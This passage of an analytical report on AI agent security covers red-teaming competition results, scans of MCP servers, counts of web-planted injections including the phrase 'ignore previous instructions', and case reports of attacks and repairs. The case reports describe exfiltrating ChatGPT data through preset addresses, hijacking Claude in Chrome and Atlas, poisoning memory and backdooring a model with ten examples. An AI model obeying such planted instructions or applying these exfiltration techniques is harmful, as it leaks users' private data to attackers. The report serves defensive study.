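The number of entrants still matters because a larger group is more likely to include a rare talent. A random 50 of the 464 entrants would have had an 11% chance of including the person who wrote the holodeck attacks. But once such an attack exists, anyone who has the text can use it with little skill.

Sharing also helped the automated attackers at Google DeepMind. Kurakin and colleagues noticed that agents running on the strongest attacking model checked the shared leaderboard more often than those running on weaker models, and converged on promising strategies sooner. The strongest model was also better at rewording attacks to arouse less suspicion.

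The risk that additional people pose to an operator depends on who they are. The competition's entrants played outsiders, who can attack without an account by planting text in an email or a web page. Giving an internal agent to another thousand employees would probably add few attackers, while a public product may attract skilled attackers long before it becomes popular.

### Entrants and real attackers

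Most users never try to hijack an agent, so an operator can't estimate the number of successful attacks by multiplying its number of users by 0.5%. The entrants also had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the agent's whole conversation with the user, they knew which action they had to cause, and they saw the response to every attempt. Gray Swan also asked vendors to switch off the filters that normally protect their models.

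For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single planted text, and warn against treating them as the frequency of attacks in the real world. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, which may have made the attacks more likely to succeed. Of the reused attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% worked with it.

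But the rates understate some risks, because an attack usually had to stay hidden from the user to count. An attacker who has already stolen documents may not care if the user finds out. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official success rate. For Opus 4.5, about a quarter of the harmful actions also passed the second check, for concealment, which implies that it carried out the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times the official rate. The rules also excluded attacks that develop over several exchanges, and a working attack counted only if the participant submitted it for judging.

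Prizes affect which attacks people look for. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, the shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and another participant could take the prize with a shorter one. Entrants therefore had a reason to shorten attacks that already worked. An attack also had to let the agent finish the user's task. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, entrants had a reason to hide their attacks. A criminal might care more about finding one email that works on thousands of inboxes.

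Even so, CAISI values competitions because fixed tests reveal less and less about models that have learned to resist known attacks.

### An earlier and larger competition

Gray Swan and the UK institute had already run a larger contest, the Agent Red Teaming challenge, in March and April 2025. Participants tried to make agents break any of 44 rules, for example by revealing confidential information. They could plant text, as in the later competition, or talk to the agent directly. The figures below for this challenge come from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a results summary (2025) and a longer article, the last two both by Gray Swan.

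| | Agent Red Teaming challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1,800,000 | 271,588 |
| Successes | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt, all models | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Lowest and highest rate for a model | 1.47% and 6.49% | 0.5% and 8.5% |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The 2025 challenge had about four times as many participants and about seven times as many attempts and successes. This is consistent with successes depending more on the number of attempts than on the number of participants. However, the two competitions used different models, tasks and scoring rules, so the similar ratios for attempts and successes may be a coincidence.

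Indirect attacks, which plant text for the agent to read, succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, while direct attacks, made by talking to the agent, succeeded 5.7% of the time. Both averages are higher than the 3.4% in the table, so they must use a different unit. Even so, the nearly fivefold difference suggests that developers had done more to protect agents from their own users than from text that strangers plant in emails and elsewhere.

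A few individuals again found many of the breaks. One of the joint leaders achieved 924 "unique breaks". If each was a different combination of model and rule, that person broke about 95% of the 968 available. Gray Swan now employs that person as a red-team engineer.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that reusing a selected set of the best attacks made most models break nearly every rule within ten attempts. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

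### Later rounds and current models

The organisers planned to repeat the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena every quarter but have run it more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Each round is meant to have new scenarios and the latest models, which keeps the test relevant but makes success rates hard to compare between rounds.

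In October 2026, Gray Swan started a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. It offers $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times as much as the first Arena. According to Reflection, one of the sponsors, participants attack agents together with the software that runs them in real products. That should bring the results closer to what users face.

The most recent contest in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* ran from November 16 to 27, 2026, and covered 24 models. Participants broke every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The contest may have included attacks other than planted text, and its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2025. The gap between the best and worst models remains very wide, and choosing a robust model is one of the most effective things an operator can do to secure an agent.

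Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says the leading models have become substantially harder to break (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). By his account, clever participants in the first contest, in September 2024, could usually jailbreak even the strongest models within about a day, and the top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. He says that attacking an agent now takes much more technical knowledge and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. He thinks a student without a technical background could still become fairly competent without years of practice.

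In one set of figures on the tracker, covering 26 models, only 1,179 of 4,508 participants (26%) ever broke a model. If this proportion holds, a growing user base will add few people who can find new attacks.

Software may replace human attackers. OpenAI's GPT-Red, built by Wallace and colleagues, has outperformed human competitors in scenarios from a 2025 competition. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned partly from techniques that people used in Gray Swan's competitions.

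Reflection hired Gray Swan to test its new open-weight model, Beam, with Shade, which could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario across 85 recorded tasks. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Shade could still find a successful attack in most scenarios. In Reflection's own tests on simulated office tasks, one fixed attack succeeded 3.1% of the time, and adding a short paragraph of safety instructions reduced that to 0.3%. Without those instructions, the rate for other open-weight models ranged from 0% for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 43.4% for Inkling 1T. Kimi K3 did far worse against Google DeepMind's adaptive attackers.

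## Measurements of deployed tools and real attack traffic

Competitions show what skilled people can do to an agent for a prize, but not how many of the tools people install are unsafe or how often people attack agents in ordinary use. Researchers and security companies have tried to count both, and their figures seem to conflict mainly because they counted different things.

### From a weakness to a successful attack

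If an agent's database tool copies the model's text straight into a database command, the code has a weakness, meaning a pattern that could cause trouble. The weakness is an exploitable flaw only if an attacker can reach it and gain something from it. For example, a trick for deleting records gains the attacker nothing if the tool already lets the agent delete any record. An attempt occurs when someone plants text to exploit the flaw, and the attack succeeds when the agent reads the text, obeys it and does the harm.

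Many weaknesses never lead to an attempted attack, and an attack can succeed without any weakness in a tool's code. In OpenAI's resignation-letter attack, the email tool worked as its makers intended, so a scan for faulty code might have found nothing wrong.

### Scans of MCP servers

Published scans of MCP servers give figures from 4% to 86%. The highest is from *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026), and the lowest is from *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro. *Parasites in the Toolchain* and Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) report figures in between.

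| Scan | Sample | What counted as a finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python repositories with more than 100 stars on GitHub | A code pattern that matches a known type of weakness | 86.0% of repositories |
| Check Point Research | 10,000 servers | A "security weakness", which could cover many kinds of problem | 40% of servers |
| *Parasites in the Toolchain* | 1,360 servers from two hosting platforms and a public list | A working tool that could perform one step of a data theft | 27.2% of servers |
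| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 machine-flagged flaws from more than 19,000 repositories | A flaw that a person judged exploitable | 4.1% of the flagged flaws |

In *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a team from two universities and the security company Chaitin looked for three types of tool, which match the three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. External ingestion tools take in outside text, privacy access tools read private data such as local files or chat history, and network access tools send text out.

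A language model read the descriptions of all 12,230 tools on the servers, and three people checked its answers. This stage identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky. The team then had an agent call these tools, using fake secrets where possible, to test whether they did what their descriptions implied. The agent confirmed this for 1,062 tools, found on 370 servers (27.2% of the servers).

More than a quarter of the servers had capabilities that could be used in a theft, but this doesn't mean they are faulty. An email server that sends mail correctly would count. Only two servers had all three types of tool, and the others could take part in a theft only in combination with other servers. However, about 30% of the servers required accounts that were hard to obtain, so some of the unconfirmed tools may work for users who have those accounts.

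Rapid7, another security vendor, also concluded that most servers carry little risk individually and that the risk grows when people combine them. Among the servers Rapid7 could run, the rarest capability was executing arbitrary code, which is often the most feared. Rapid7's summary gives no counts.

Kumar and colleagues, most of them at New Mexico State University, searched the source code of 191 repositories for weaknesses, using software that analyses code without running it. They found 15,962, an average of about 84 per repository. This method can't establish whether an attacker could exploit them.

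More than half of the findings concerned missing or faulty checks on who is calling the server and what they may do. These checks are vital for a server on the open internet, but matter much less for one that runs on a user's own computer and answers only that user's agent. Oliveira and Fiser did not count missing checks, because most MCP servers lack them. Applying the same rule to the weaknesses that Kumar and colleagues found would leave out up to 46% of them.

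Kumar and colleagues also rated each type of weakness using public databases of software flaws and attacks. The type closest to prompt injection, the confused deputy, scored 5 out of 100, compared with 83 for SQL injection. They acknowledge that such scores may miss much of the risk, because the harm depends on what the server can reach. A company that repaired its servers in order of these scores might fix the problem most specific to agents last.

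### How many flagged flaws are real

Oliveira and Fiser tried to separate exploitable flaws from other weaknesses. An AI agent running on Gemini read the code in the repositories and flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities. A second agent, using the same model, reviewed the list and kept just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which kept 438. The researchers then reviewed those 438 by hand and judged 93 exploitable.

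More than half of the 438 were false alarms because the agent had ignored the context. It sometimes reported a way to alter a database through a tool that already allowed people to alter it. The researchers add that some of these weaknesses could still become dangerous, for example if an attacker controls the connection between an agent and its model.

They then estimated that about 770 of the 19,000 repositories contain an exploitable flaw, with a range of 600 to 1,650. But they got 770 by applying the 4.1% to repositories, and that figure is a share of flagged flaws. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 flaws left after the second pass gives about 610 exploitable flaws. The number of affected repositories would be lower, because some have several flaws (the 93 confirmed ones came from 68 repositories). Flaws that the agents missed would raise the total, and nobody checked the 1,849 that the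 third agent rejected.

For anyone maintaining such servers, the false alarms may matter more than the total. A person would have had to read about 25 reports to find each exploitable flaw without the third agent, compared with just under five with it. However, the agent also threw out an unknown number of real flaws.

The number of servers is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because one flaw in a widely used server could expose more people than hundreds of flaws in servers that nobody installs. The rapid growth in repositories led Oliveira and Fiser to wonder whether MCP servers outnumbered their users. Of the 370 servers with confirmed risky tools in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, 82 had more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity.

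### Maintenance and malicious tools

A scan's results apply only to the version of a server that the researchers tested. Kumar and colleagues, for example, downloaded the repositories they studied on January 5, 2026. Since an MCP server can change its tools at any time, an operator who relies on a scan has to repeat it.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check tools. The automated analysis ran for 255 hours, and the manual checks took another 214, or about 63 seconds per tool. At that rate, an operator with 100 tools could do the manual part in under two hours. Repeating it every week would take about 90 hours a year, mostly spent on tools that had not changed. Software that compared versions and sent only the changed tools for review should save much of that time. The amount saved depends on how often tools change, which a single scan can't measure.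 The checks covered only what the tools could do, and a search for exploitable flaws would take longer.

Some tools show signs of hasty work. The same team reports that several servers did not run reliably even when set up correctly. Oliveira and Fiser found traces of AI-generated code, such as emoji and excessive comments, in 42.6% of the repositories with exploitable flaws, and estimate that at least 20% of all repositories contain such code. The comparison is weak because the 20% is a deliberately cautious minimum. It also doesn't show that AI-generated code caused the flaws.

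Some tools are malicious from the start, and others become malicious when malware infects them. Check Point Research describes GlassWorm, malware that uses invisible characters to hide in developers' software extensions. It copied itself into MCP packages across more than 150 repositories and used an AI tool to write plausible descriptions of its changes. The repository count doesn't measure how many people installed an infected package or what the malware took from them.

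Developers can also publish dangerous files by accident. Claude Code, a coding agent, keeps a settings file of the commands a developer has approved, and some of those commands contain passwords or access keys. Check Point Research examined about 46,500 published packages and found this file in 428. Roughly 33 of the 428, or about one in 13, contained working credentials. Publishing the file is a weakness, and it is closer to an exploitable flaw when the credentials work. These counts do not establish whether anyone used the credentials.

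Tool registries are growing too quickly for careful human review. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that mcp.so gathered more than 20,000 tools in about a year, and SkillsMP gathered more than 934,000 within several months. Checking the larger collection by hand, at 63 seconds per tool, would take one person about eight years.

Automatic scanners are not yet reliable. Hu and colleagues had language models write malicious tools, at a cost of one to four cents each, and hid malicious code in 5,727 real tools. They then tested general malware detectors and scanners made for agent tools. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones. Because the malicious tools were made for the experiment, the results show how easily such a tool might get past a registry's checks, but don't measure how many have done so.

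### Instructions planted on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to count injection attempts. Khodayari is an independent researcher, and the others work at the University of Louisiana and CISPA, a German security research centre.

The researchers searched 1.2 billion pages for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and then removed tutorials and articles that only discussed such attacks. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 searched. Searches of two services that catalogue internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections.

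Only 13 of these injections were meant to extract secrets or the model's system prompt, and another 157 contained harmful commands, such as deleting files or database tables. The most common aim was to make an AI system produce useless output, often by telling it to return random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI companies from reusing a site's content or to expose automated visitors. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed about four-fifths of the injections on their own sites. Many of the injections were therefore protests against data collection, which pose little threat to the operator of an email agent.

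A few sites also have a large effect on the count. One pattern, which asks for a story about a given subject, appears on 1,463 pages across two sites. Redesigning one of them could noticeably change the total even if no other site changed.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, supplying each page in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models given plain text, but was 0.6% for closed models across all formats. Some injections failed for reasons unrelated to security, because about a quarter of the runs that used a website's full raw response ended in errors, mainly when the input was too long.

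A run counted as successful if the model followed the planted instruction, even if it only switched to German. The models were summarising pages, not carrying out tasks, so the 1.6% measures how often they followed planted instructions, not how often this caused harm. Multiplying it by the number of injections on the web would not estimate the number of victims, because many injections would do no damage even if every agent followed them.

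Many injections stay online for a long time. Of the affected pages for which the researchers found archived copies, 93% already had an injection three months earlier and 66% had one a year earlier. These figures exclude injections that disappeared before October 2025, so they overstate how long a typical one lasts. In January 2026 the researchers rechecked the 4,608 injections in ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs. Only about 5% were visible to a human reader, and about a third were gone, although some sites may have hidden them from automated browsers.

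One page in 124,000 is probably too low, because the search could miss injections in other languages or with unfamiliar wording. It also couldn't detect injections in private messages, on pages that require a login, or on sites that show them only to AI agents. Agents also don't visit pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, but relatively common on some kinds of site that agents might use, such as job boards and shops.

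Google searched the same archive and found that most apparent injections were harmless, often because they came from teaching material. According to SecurityWeek, it used Gemini and human reviewers to filter out the harmless ones. Khodayari and colleagues report that Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but did not estimate how common they were. If Google had found only 13 in November, for example, a 32% rise would mean about four more.

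The malicious injections that Google found were mostly crude. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as reporting few uses of the data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025, and inferring that attackers had not yet adopted them at scale. This supports a fairly relaxed view of prompt injection on the open web in early 2026, but it provides little evidence about email or shared documents, where an attacker can choose the victim and leave no public trace.

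### Attacks in company traffic

Security companies can see some of that private traffic. Check Point, which sells AI security products, says on its promotional page *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) that indirect prompt injections "rose fivefold in 3 months". The underlying report makes a more limited claim.

Check Point Research tracked how often its products marked prompts as malicious. Between March and May 2026, the median detection rate for long prompts rose about fivefold to nearly 1%, while the rate for short prompts stayed roughly the same. Long prompts are more likely to contain web pages, documents and tool outputs, so the report calls the pattern "consistent with" indirect prompt injection becoming a practical threat.

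The rise may well reflect more attacks, but Check Point could also have changed its detector or gained customers with different kinds of traffic. Agents may also have begun to read more security articles that quote attacks, which caused many false alarms in Google's search. A detector that wrongly flagged one in every 125 harmless long prompts would report a rate of 0.8% without a single attack. False alarms could explain the fivefold rise only if their rate had also risen. To settle the question, Check Point would need to have people review a random sample of the flagged prompts from each month, as Oliveira and Fiser did with flagged flaws.

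The same report also cites counts of other kinds of attack. The monitoring company GreyNoise recorded about 91,000 sessions in one quarter in which attackers probed language-model systems. The report presents these as attacks on exposed infrastructure, which don't require fooling a model. It also cites 50 cases, found by Microsoft, of companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. Clicking one of these links made the user's AI system remember the company as a trusted source. The 31 companies responsible were legitimate businesses seeking better recommendations, so a security team that counted only criminals would miss them.

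Even a perfect count of detections would be a poor guide to the number of successful attacks. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts one month and a filter catches 90% of them. The next month, they make 1,500 attempts using a new technique, and the filter catches only half. Detections fall from 900 to 750, which looks like an improvement, but missed attacks rise from 100 to 750. Some missed attacks will fail anyway, because the model ignores the instruction or a permission rule blocks the action, so the company has to examine what its agents did to find out how many succeeded.

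## Case reports: repairs to agents already in use

Case reports can show how the maker of a working agent responded after someone found a way into it, how long the repair took and sometimes how a variant of the attack got past the repair. Counts of flaws and detections leave out these details, though case reports don't show how often such attacks happen.

Researchers, most of whom work for companies that sell security products, found all the flaws described here. None of their reports documents a theft by criminals. Most of the attacks were demonstrations, but in two cases the researchers got into companies' live systems.

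### An old flaw in McKinsey's Lilli

Lilli is an internal AI platform that employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use to search the firm's research and discuss client work. In February 2026 the security company CodeWall attacked it with an automated agent that had no account. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, within two hours the agent could read and change the whole database.

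The agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses to which other software sends requests for Lilli. Twenty-two required no login, and one of these saved users' searches to the database. McKinsey's developers had used parameterised queries, which prevent SQL injection, for the text of each search but not for the names of the data fields, so the agent put database commands in the names.

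CodeWall reports that its agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files. According to SmarterX, a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the agent had reached only the files' names. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) reports that an investigation found no evidence of unauthorised access to client data. The accounts differ partly because CodeWall lists what its agent could reach, while McKinsey describes what it believes anyone took.

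CodeWall emailed McKinsey on March 1. The next day McKinsey closed the endpoints that needed no login, took its development environment offline and blocked public access to the documentation. CodeWall published its account a week later, too soon for anyone to know whether a variant would turn up.

The attack did not depend on fooling a model. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted in The Stack, called the failures classic application security. But the database also held 95 sets of system prompts and model settings, which the agent could have rewritten to remove Lilli's safety instructions or slant its advice without changing its code. Closing the endpoint would not undo such a change, so after a break-in the operator of an AI platform also has to compare the prompts with a trusted copy.

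### Who should repair MCP's local connections

An application can start an MCP server on its own computer by running a command from its settings, and the official MCP software kits run whatever command they receive. This is harmless if only the computer's owner can edit the settings, but a stranger who can edit them can run any program.

ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the security company OX Security found the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that lets users set up custom servers, and then looked for it elsewhere. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes more than 30 reports to developers and six live services on which the team ran commands. In several products, an attacker could enter the command through the product's own interface, without fooling a model. But in the code editor Windsurf, an attacker could plant text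 that ran a command when the agent read it, without any action by the user.

OX Security asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to change the kits. OX Security says Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers were responsible for checking the input. This position has some merit, because software that starts programs has to run commands and can't easily verify who supplied them. But so many developers make the same mistake that a safer default would probably take less work than repairing every product.

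When OX Security published its list of ten affected products, developers had separately patched three. One other product had a warning, and the remaining six were listed only as reported.

A central repair might not have ended the work either. OX Security suggested, among other things, that the kits run only approved commands. But a product called Upsonic already had such a list, and the researchers got past it by adding harmful arguments to approved commands. A useful list would have to cover arguments too, and someone would have to update it whenever a new server needed a new command.

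### One browser extension, four reports

Claude in Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that can read pages, click and type in any account where the user is signed in. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* reports that it has more than three million users. The extension has an unusually full public record of flaws and repairs, which comes from Koi, the security company LayerX and two news outlets. The Hacker News (2026) covered research by Manifold Security, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* covered research by Zenity.

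| Flaw | What the attacker needed | Reported | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | A website that the user visits | December 26, 2025 | Extension fixed January 15, 2026; an outside supplier's part fixed February 19 |
| Planted email | The user's email address | December 2025 and January 2026 | Classed as "informative"; no fix by August 2026 |
| ClaudeBleed | Another extension in the user's browser | April 27, 2026 | Partial fix May 6 |
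| Forged click | Another extension in the user's browser | May 21, 2026 | No fix by July 14 |

ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and the forged click all exploited a feature Anthropic built to introduce new users to the extension. At first, any page on claude.ai or one of its subdomains could send the extension text, which Claude treated as the user's request. One subdomain hosted another company's CAPTCHA (a test that tells people from bots), including an outdated copy with a flaw. Any website could load that copy invisibly and use it to give Claude instructions. Anthropic responded by making the extension accept messages only from claude.ai itself.

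The new check identified the page but not the source of the code running on it. LayerX showed that another extension, even one with no special permissions, could run a script on claude.ai and pass the check. Anthropic then added approval requests, which LayerX got around by opening Claude's side panel in a mode that skips them.

Anthropic also restricted outside callers to nine preset tasks, but Manifold found that a script could start one by faking a click on a button. Three of the tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar. By default the user still had to approve them, but anyone who had switched on "Act without asking" would not have been asked.

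Browsers record whether a click came from a person, so Manifold says one line of code would be enough to reject fake clicks. Anthropic closed Manifold's report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News later unpacked the extension, eight versions after the one Manifold first reported, and found the flaw still there.

The flaw returned twice, but in a weaker form each time. In December an attacker could use any website to give Claude any instruction. By July the attacker had to get a malicious extension into the user's browser and could choose from only nine tasks. Counting the reports would hide this progress. Removing the feature would probably have stopped the flaw from returning, and Anthropic had told LayerX in April that it would remove the part that received the messages.

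Missing checks like these are ordinary software flaws, but LayerX also exploited weaknesses in how Claude made decisions. When Claude asked for confirmation, LayerX's script kept sending "Yes, proceed" until Claude complied. Claude consistently refused to share some company files with outsiders, so the script renamed the "Share" button "Request feedback" and told Claude to click that. Proper checks on messages would have blocked this attacker but wouldn't have made Claude any harder to fool.

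Ofonagoro (2026), in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*, reports that a malicious extension could manipulate several agents, including Claude in Chrome and those in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

### Agents doing what they were built to do

Zenity attacked Claude in Chrome with a planted email, without needing another extension. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, hidden text in the email got Claude to run the attacker's code, which could read the inbox and share the user's Google Drive files. Anthropic labeled the report of this attack "informative," which usually means that a company plans no specific repair.

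Zenity also hijacked OpenAI's Atlas browser, using a comment on the social network X. In one demonstration, the agent sent phishing messages to all of the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another, it filled an Amazon shopping cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Restrictions prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button but not from using Amazon's AI assistant, Rufus, so it asked Rufus to place the order.

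Zenity told OpenAI about this in January 2026, a month after OpenAI had described its repair of the resignation-letter attack. SecurityWeek reports that there is no easy patch, because the attack relies on the product's intended ability to read web pages and act in the user's accounts. Confirmation requests offer only partial protection. Zenity Labs' *Hardening OpenAI's Atlas* describes tests in which Atlas only sometimes asked before opening a link.

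*Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) distinguishes bugs, which vendors fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes. Borah's claim that two rounds of patches in 2026 brought "no reduction in exposure" goes too far, since the January patch stopped arbitrary websites from instructing Claude. The distinction is still useful for planning upkeep. Once Anthropic makes the extension reject fake clicks, a simple automated test can confirm after every update that it still does. But no test can confirm that Claude will ignore every email like Zenity's, so an operator has to keep trying new attacks or limit what Claude can do after reading mail.

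Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) supports the second course. The security company compares several attacks on browser agents to decades-old web attacks, which website and browser developers learned to block. It attributes the attacks on agents to inadequate isolation between agents and users' data.

### Getting data out of ChatGPT

Limits on what an agent can do also need repair if they are too narrow. In earlier attacks on ChatGPT, attackers planted instructions to add private data to the end of a web address and open that address, which would send the data out. OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from altering addresses.

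Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains how the security company got around this. Its planted email supplied a ready-made web address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening these addresses one after another, without having to change any of them. To keep the characters in order, Radware made a numbered copy of every address for each position in the text. Ten positions required (26 + 10) × 10 = 360 addresses, not counting spaces.

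OpenAI's rule had blocked only one way of using the channel. Neither attack would have worked if ChatGPT could open only addresses that the user or operator had approved, but then ChatGPT also couldn't have followed most links in a user's email.

Radware found a similar gap in the rules for ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory after using a connector, such as the one for Gmail, in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then a connector. Radware therefore hid instructions in a file. When a user shared the file, ChatGPT saved a rule to read the attacker's email before answering any message.

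Radware reported its attacks on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities on December 16, 81 days later. Less than nine months later, Check Point published another way to extract Gmail data through ChatGPT. OpenAI took down the internal service involved, according to ThreatCluster (2026).

### Tools that change after approval

In April 2025 Invariant Labs connected an agent to a user's WhatsApp account through one MCP server and added a malicious server of its own (*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, 2025). The malicious server at first offered a harmless tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time it started, after the user had approved the tool, it supplied a new description with instructions for the agent to send all WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number and include the user's chat history.

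The agent never had to call the malicious tool, because the model reads the descriptions of all its tools. For the same reason, running the server in a sandbox would not have helped. The user still had to confirm each outgoing message, but the request showed an unfamiliar phone number and what looked like the single word "Hi". The stolen text was off the right-hand edge, visible only by scrolling.

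WhatsApp's software worked normally in this demonstration. The flaw was in applications such as Cursor, which did not tell users when a tool's description changed. An application could fix this by asking users to approve a tool again whenever its description changes. Invariant Labs does not report a repair date or a reply from the applications' makers.

That would not have stopped the variant Invariant Labs added two days later. It put the instructions in an ordinary WhatsApp message, so the user didn't need to install a malicious server. It was somewhat harder to get working and took the user's contacts instead of the chat history.

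Requesting approval again would also produce many requests. The security company PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, and 931 of them (37%) changed within six weeks. Their makers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 descriptions. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, four of which could. These figures come from The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026), which groups PromptArmor's study with the forged click and two other attacks from July 2026, although the study is a count and not an attack.

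If connectors change independently at this rate, an operator with ten of them has a 99% chance of at least one change in any six-week period. On average, the operator would have about 11 new tools or rewritten descriptions to read in that time. Manual checks in *Parasites in the Toolchain* took 63 seconds per tool, so this would take only about 12 minutes. It is harder to notice the changes and to stay alert when nearly all of them are harmless.

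### Damage that outlasts the repair

The other two July findings concern attacks whose effects would remain after a developer had fixed the vulnerability. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) describes software that writes a single email to plant a false memory in a personal agent, without using information about how the victim has set up the agent. The software scores each draft on whether the agent stores the memory and whether the agent's reply gives the user any sign that it did. In tests that The Next Web describes, the emails passed normal spam filters, and the agent saved the attacker's instructions more than half the time.

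A developer could train the agent to resist such emails, but the false memories already stored would still influence it. Someone would have to search the agent's memories for every affected user and decide which entries to delete. That would be much easier if the agent had recorded where each entry came from.

In the other attack, Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than £75. After training on ten tainted examples, the model wrote code with a hidden security hole, even in response to requests it had never seen. A company using such a model would have to replace it and check all the code it had written, because there would be no malicious email to filter or tool to remove. The company might never notice the problem, since the model would otherwise seem to work normally.

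### How long repairs take

The repairs with known dates took between one day, for Lilli, and 81 days, for Radware's attacks on ChatGPT. Anthropic took 20 days to fix ShadowPrompt in its extension, but users with older versions may have stayed exposed until the CAPTCHA's maker fixed its part, 55 days after Koi's report. Anthropic's partial fix for ClaudeBleed took nine days, and LayerX bypassed it soon after.

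Some repairs disrupt ordinary users more than others, which may explain some of these differences. McKinsey lost nothing by requiring a login, whereas OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT able to read mail and open links. Disruption can't explain why the forged click still had no fix after 54 days, since the repair needed only one extra line of code.

Zenity reports that some makers of browser agents quickly patched the problems it found, while others left them unpatched because they considered the behaviour intended. Operators therefore can't rely on vendors alone for repairs. The Hacker News advised users of Claude in Chrome to turn off "Act without asking" and review any extension that could read or change data on claude.ai. An operator would have to do this for every employee's browser.

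These intervals measure elapsed time, not the amount of work each repair took. OpenAI's 81 days included four weeks between the confirmation that Radware's attack worked and the next recorded contact, which came only after Radware asked for an update. The published timeline doesn't show whether the engineering took an afternoon or most of the remaining time.

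## What upkeep costs and how to measure it

Companies publish some of the costs of keeping an AI system secure, such as the extra computing a filter needs or the prize money for finding attacks. They seldom publish staff time, which may well be the largest cost. The published figures don't add up to a reliable total, but they help show which costs grow with an agent's tools and which with its users.

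### Running a filter

The most detailed figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to stop people from using a chatbot to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These filters defend against jailbreaks in a narrow field, so a filter for planted emails could cost more or less.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the first version of their classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Within a year, testers had found two ways past that version. An attacker could split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless by itself.

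Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the repair in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the separate filters for questions and answers with a single filter that reads the whole exchange. The new filter cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, they put a smaller filter in front of it that passed on only about a tenth of the traffic. In the final version, the first filter is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot has already produced while writing its answer. The probe costs almost nothing to run and sends 5.5% of traffic to the second filter.

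| Version | Computing cost (old version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Requests refused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Probe, then filter | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

If the old version added 23.7% to the computing bill, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This fits the estimate of roughly 1% in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

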